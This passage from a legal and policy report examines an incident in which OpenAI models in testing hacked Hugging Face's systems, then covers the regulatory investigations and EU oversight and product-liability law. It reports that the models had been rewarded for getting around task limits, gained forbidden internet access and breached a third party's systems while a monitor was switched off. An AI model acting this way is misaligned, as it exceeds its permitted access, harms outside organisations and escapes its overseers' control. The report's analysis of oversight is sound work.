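OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed to it. It also accepted some responsibility as the designer. In one training run, models had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their tasks, which may have taught them to do it again.

OpenAI was less consistent about the warnings. The summary says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day says "could have". "Should have" implies that OpenAI failed to do something it ought to have done, whereas "could have" implies only that events might have gone differently. Different people may have written the two documents, but the summary's wording would be much more useful in a negligence case against OpenAI.

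Outsiders have not examined most of these decisions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, to review the incident, and they published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excludes the warnings in May and June, the response on 5 July, and the week it took OpenAI to recognise its own models. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the warnings.

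OpenAI has since made its chain-of-thought monitor compulsory for every training run and test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It has promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

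The 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these changes because it makes stopping the default after a severe alert. On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. If the alert had counted as severe, the new rule would have stopped the test unless somebody had a good reason to let it run. The rule would also protect an on-call engineer who is unsure and does not want to be blamed for interrupting expensive work.

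Half an hour would be far too long in a stock market. If Knight's losses built up evenly, it lost about $300 million in its first 30 minutes. OpenAI's models took days to reach Hugging Face's systems after first gaining forbidden internet access in July, so a pause of that kind could have worked. Later systems may move faster, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

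Stricter oversight also slows development. OpenAI paused one kind of training on models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. If most severe alerts are false, OpenAI's responders may start dismissing them by habit, as Claude Code's users did with approval prompts.

### Investigations by the states and the FTC

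By mid-October 2026 the incident had led to official investigations. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating all three organizations. Two weeks later the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News). In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, the FTC asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to an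 unnamed source in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The same source said the FTC plans to make senior executives testify. The FTC is using the subpoenas to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and they do not establish that either company broke the law.

News reports often describe such models as "rogue", which can make the company sound like a bystander. At a Reuters event on 25 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to this way of talking about AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson accused companies of describing agents as if they were people to avoid liability. Ferguson said that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

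The comparison is not exact, because nobody at OpenAI told the models to enter Hugging Face's systems. But Ferguson's conclusion does not depend on the comparison. OpenAI chose the test, decided which safeguards to leave out, and let the test continue after an alert.

The lack of an instruction matters more in criminal law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September that American hacking laws fit AI agents poorly. The main one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who "intentionally access" a computer, and OpenAI's employees apparently did not intend their models to do so. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers such agents.

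Consumer protection law may not fit well either. The FTC can act against practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers, but Hugging Face is a business, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. The FTC might have a better case if OpenAI's marketing promised safeguards that the company did not have. That may be why the subpoenas ask for marketing material.

In 2024 Ferguson took a narrow view of the FTC's powers over AI. He opposed its action against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because other people, not Rytr, would have misused the tool. The Rytr and OpenAI cases are compatible, since OpenAI was running its own models.

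Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. If the companies cannot agree, Hugging Face would probably have to rely on the same uncertain negligence arguments as PocketOS.

### A legal duty or a company policy

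Knight had a legal duty to run automatic checks before anything went wrong. The SEC could compare the firm's controls with a list of requirements, without having to prove that Knight intended harm or that a particular investor lost money. OpenAI's decision not to monitor these tests was largely a matter of its own policy. Investigators therefore have to find a general law that it might have broken, and they started looking only after another company was harmed.

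Yet the rule did not prevent Knight's accident. Knight had been breaking it for more than a year, and the SEC acted only after the firm had lost $460 million. Knight also had a strong financial reason to prevent such a loss, but that and the legal duty were not enough when nobody tested whether the controls would stop a faulty system.

The case for a legal duty is stronger at an AI company because more of the harm can fall on others. Knight lost its own money, but OpenAI's models entered somebody else's systems. In October the Trump administration announced that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi. This requirement could help the next victim discover an intrusion sooner, but it would not require companies to have a monitor running beforehand.

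Lawmakers could not simply copy the Market Access Rule for AI models. A broker can define a mistaken order in numbers, such as a price far from the market or a position above a limit. Defining in advance what an AI model should not do is much harder. A monitor that judges the model's reasoning will sometimes be wrong, so an executive could not honestly certify that it catches everything.

An executive could certify that the monitor runs on every test of a sufficiently capable model and that a named person is on duty to stop the test. The certificate could also state how many deliberately planted violations the monitor and that person caught in the past year. An executive at Knight would have had difficulty signing it, because a single faulty order sent through SMARS as a trial could have exposed the missing check. At OpenAI, anyone preparing the certificate would have had to find out why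 the monitor was switched off for tests in which models were supposed to carry out attacks.

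## European Union law: oversight duties and product liability

OpenAI decided for itself whether to monitor its tests and who could stop them. Companies have less choice when the European Union classes an AI system as high-risk. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider must design such a system so that people can monitor and stop it, and the deployer must appoint someone to do so. Victims can't get compensation under the Act and have to use other laws, mainly the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

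EU law thus separates oversight from accountability, meaning the duty to explain a harm and face the consequences. An employee who oversees a system may owe the victim nothing, while the company that made it may be liable for the whole loss even though it had no part in the decision that led to the harm.

### What the provider must build in

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit and emergency calls. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A coding agent would not normally count as high-risk, so these duties would not have applied to the PocketOS deletion even if it had happened in Europe.

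*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to equip the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. *Article 13* (European Commission online edition) requires the provider to write instructions that state how accurate the system is, which foreseeable uses or misuses could make it dangerous, and what human oversight it needs.

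The main rules on oversight are in *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition. The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally.
2. Remain aware of their own tendency towards automation bias.
3. Interpret its output correctly.
4. Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system.
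5. Stop the system safely with a button or similar control.

The list covers most of what a reviewer needs, but it does not mention time. A dispatcher with a working override button and 15 seconds per call can intervene but may not have time to see why she should. Her lawyer could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that speed, as the Act requires.

For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Otherwise the Act does not specify the number of reviewers. Nor does it expressly require an automated monitor that can block a dangerous action, though a provider may build one in as an oversight measure.

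### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. The deployer must monitor the system in use and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger people even when used as instructed, the deployer must stop using it and promptly tell the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately.

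These duties fall on the organisation. The Act does not make the employee who oversees the system personally responsible for doing it well, although employment or criminal law might. That makes a moral crumple zone less likely, because an inspector has to ask who trained the employee and whether she could overrule the system.

But deployers keep their freedom to organise their staff and resources. No article limits how many decisions one person may review in an hour, so an inspector would have to argue that a particular workload left the reviewer without the "necessary support".

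### Monitoring after the sale

Some faults show up only when cases from many customers are compared. If an emergency-call system misjudges two heart attacks a year at each of 30 ambulance services, each service may put its two cases down to bad luck. The provider, which could see all 60, might find a pattern.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. This monitoring is much slower than an automated monitor that blocks an action as it happens, and it helps future users more than the person already harmed. It also depends on deployers noticing and reporting errors. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

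Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to the listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Software that reads mammograms would usually fall under the later date.

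ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the amendment delayed the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets the duties of providers and deployers. It did not directly postpone the article on post-market monitoring, which is in another chapter that formally began to apply in August 2026. But the monitoring article covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define them apply.

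### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they think the duty it imposes is badly designed.

The Act places the duty to address automation bias on the provider, but the provider controls only some of the causes. It designs the screen and writes the instructions. The deployer decides how many cases each person reviews and what happens to reviewers who slow the work down, and it influences how tired they are. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to provide training and support should include protection against automation bias. This reading is sensible, but a deployer could dispute it because the article on deployers does not mention automation bias.

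A provider might also comply by adding a sentence to the manual warning reviewers not to trust the system too much. Such a warning is unlikely to work, since doctors trained in AI and programmers who knew its risks still trusted it too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier want courts to require measures that reduce this bias, because the Act demands effective oversight.

Proving a breach would be hard. One bad approval does not prove automation bias, because attentive reviewers also make mistakes. An expert could check the logs for signs of it, such as 400 approvals in a row at three seconds each. But even a pattern may be ambiguous when there is no agreed right answer.

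Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring system. Its provider treats a result as unfair if a minority group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. If the employer's reviewer lets the result stand, she may have trusted the system too much, or she may have looked at the applications and judged the choice fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage, so it does not settle which she did.

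Pushing reviewers to distrust the system also has drawbacks. A dispatcher who overrules every low ranking sends ambulances to people who can wait, leaving fewer for urgent cases. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

They suggest that the best check would be an experimental test of each oversight arrangement, though they doubt that European lawmakers will demand anything so expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also predicts that testing will be complex, partly because nobody has clearly defined "effective" oversight. For a large deployer, however, planting a few known errors need not cost much, and an inspector could then discuss how many the reviewers caught rather than their state of mind.

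### Software as a product

The second law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces one from 1985. According to the corrected official text of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, but an update that substantially changes a product can bring it under the new ones.

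Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free software that people develop outside any business is exempt. English law does not yet treat software on its own as a product.

Liability is strict, but the injured person must still prove a defect and that it caused her injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive makes this easier to prove in several ways:

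- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The preamble gives the example of a product that cannot record the logs the law requires.
- If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for example because she would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, she need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

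The maker can rebut each presumption. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence in some cases.

These rules partly close Matthias's responsibility gap for machines that learn while in use, at least for financial compensation. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

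### An ambulance that came too late

Suppose an ambulance service buys a new AI system in 2028 that ranks emergency calls by urgency. A woman calls about nausea and jaw pain, which can be signs of a heart attack, and the system ranks her call as low urgency. The product includes a monitor that should compare callers' words with the rankings and flag any mismatch, but it flags nothing. A dispatcher with 15 seconds per call approves the ranking. The ambulance takes 90 minutes to arrive. The woman survives with permanent heart damage and losses of €300,000.

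Under the AI Act, the authorities could ask the provider whether the dispatcher could see the symptoms behind the ranking, and whether the instructions disclosed how often the ranking was wrong. They could ask the ambulance service why it allowed only 15 seconds. Either organisation might face a substantial fine, but the patient would receive none of it.

She could instead sue the provider under the Directive. The monitor's failure to raise an alert would help her case, because a court must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. The preamble compares such products to smoke alarms. One miss would not automatically make the monitor defective, since the public may not be entitled to expect it to catch everything.

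The dispatcher's haste could also help the patient's claim. According to the preamble, makers must allow for foreseeable behaviour that results from "a lack of concentration", and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A provider that relied on busy dispatchers to catch its system's errors, much as Uber relied on its safety driver in Tempe, may therefore have sold a defective product.

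If the court finds that a defect helped to cause the injury, the provider cannot reduce its liability by blaming the dispatcher. Under Article 13 of the Directive, an "act or omission of a third party" does not reduce the provider's liability. The preamble's example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw, but the wording is broad enough to include a careless approval. Carelessness by the patient, or by someone she is responsible for, can reduce her claim.

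| What contributed to the injury | Provider owes the patient | Whom the provider can pursue |
|---|---|---|
| A defect and the dispatcher's approval | €300,000 | The ambulance service, if national law allows |
| A defect in a monitor that another company supplied | €300,000 | The monitor's maker, with an exception for small firms |
| A defect and the patient's own carelessness, which the court puts at 20% | €240,000 | Nobody |
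| The dispatcher's mistake alone | Nothing | Nobody |

The provider has only a limited right to recover money from others. Under the Directive, a company that has compensated the victim can claim from other companies the Directive makes liable, such as the supplier of a faulty component. The ambulance service would not normally be one of them, because it only used the product. To recover money from the service, the provider would need a claim under national law or a term in their contract. If a national court put 40% of the responsibility on the service, the provider could recover €120,000. A provider with no such claim would bear the whole loss.

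This differs from the outcome in *Benavides*, where Tesla owed only a third of the compensation because the jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver. Under the EU rule, a maker in Tesla's position would owe the bystanders the full amount and would have to recover the driver's share from him. The company would bear the risk that he cannot pay, instead of the victims.

The patient has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable, but the ambulance service may be free to delete its logs after six months. If the provider never had a copy, it cannot disclose one, and the court would not presume a defect just because the service had deleted its logs.

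### Industry's objections

Technology trade associations opposed several of these rules while the EU was negotiating them. They argued that no developer can remove every bug from complex software, and that strict liability would raise prices, delay products and burden small firms that cannot get insurance. They also feared that claimants would use disclosure to obtain trade secrets.

The final text addresses some of this. A bug can create liability only if it makes the product less safe than people are entitled to expect. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and can keep trade secrets confidential. A company that builds a small firm's software into a larger product can also agree not to seek to recover compensation from that firm.

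The objection to the presumptions is stronger. Suppose 100 people bring similar claims, each with a 55% chance that a defect caused the injury. If judges treat 55% as likely, the maker pays all 100, although its product probably injured only about 55 of them. Under a stricter standard of proof, it might pay nobody, and those 55 would go without compensation because they could not explain how the software works. Making the maker pay too many people seems easier to accept, because it has the test results and can use them to rebut the presumption.

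Providers can also object that they will pay for their customers' understaffing. In the ambulance example, the provider did not choose the 15 seconds. But unlike the patient, it knew, or could have asked, how its customers would use the system, and it can refuse to sell to a service that will not staff the job properly.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

Under the Directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. They cannot claim for the defective product itself or for property used only for work. Data get less protection than physical property. If faulty software ruins a laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work, she can claim for the laptop but not for files that she used even partly for work.

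PocketOS would have no claim under the Directive, because it is a company that lost business data. A private subscriber whose coding agent deletes her family photographs might have one, if the agent was defective and she had no backup. The liability cap in Anthropic's consumer terms would not limit her claim, because a contract cannot reduce what the maker owes an injured person under the Directive.

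Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a product liability claim. These are the main harms caused by many of the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and education. A qualified applicant rejected by a defective hiring system may lose a year's salary but have no product liability claim against its maker.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

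In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a provider or deployer had broken a relevant duty, such as the duty to monitor the system, a court could in some cases have presumed that this fault caused the AI's harmful output. The proposal covered any loss that national law compensates, so it could have helped companies as well as job applicants who had been rejected. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

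Victims can still sue a careless deployer, but only under national law. A rejected job applicant would have to show what the employer did wrong and that this was why she didn't get the job, without the EU-wide help with proof that a physically injured person gets when suing a manufacturer. The same software error could lead to different results in France and Poland.

The withdrawn proposal would have helped the ambulance patient less than one might expect. Its preamble excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person then acted on it, on the ground that a human decision is easy to trace. The dispatcher's click is easy to trace, but it is much harder to establish whether she made her own judgement or merely passed on the AI's recommendation.

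### When a score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's highest court faced a similar problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. After a bank refused somebody a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

The argument mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, generally forbids a machine alone from making decisions that seriously affect people. It allows exceptions when the person consents, when a contract requires such a decision, or when legislation authorises the decision with safeguards. If the bank's employee made the decision, the rule would not cover SCHUFA's score.

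The court held that the score can itself be the automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, an employee's formal power to decide otherwise does not matter. They conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

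Suppose an employer's hiring system rejects 200 applicants, and a manager confirms all 200 rejections in ten minutes. She is competent and trained, and she can override the software. But at three seconds per applicant, she has probably added nothing to its decisions, so the employer would need one of the exceptions. If she had spent five minutes on each application, or almost 17 hours in total, the employer would have a much better case that she made the decisions herself.

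The judgment does not say how much reliance on the system is too much. A high rate of agreement with the system proves little by itself, so a court would also want to know how long the manager spent on her review and what she saw. The rejected applicant could claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR, including for losses that the Product Liability Directive does not cover. The applicant would still have to prove that the breach caused harm, which is difficult if a careful manager might have made the same decision.
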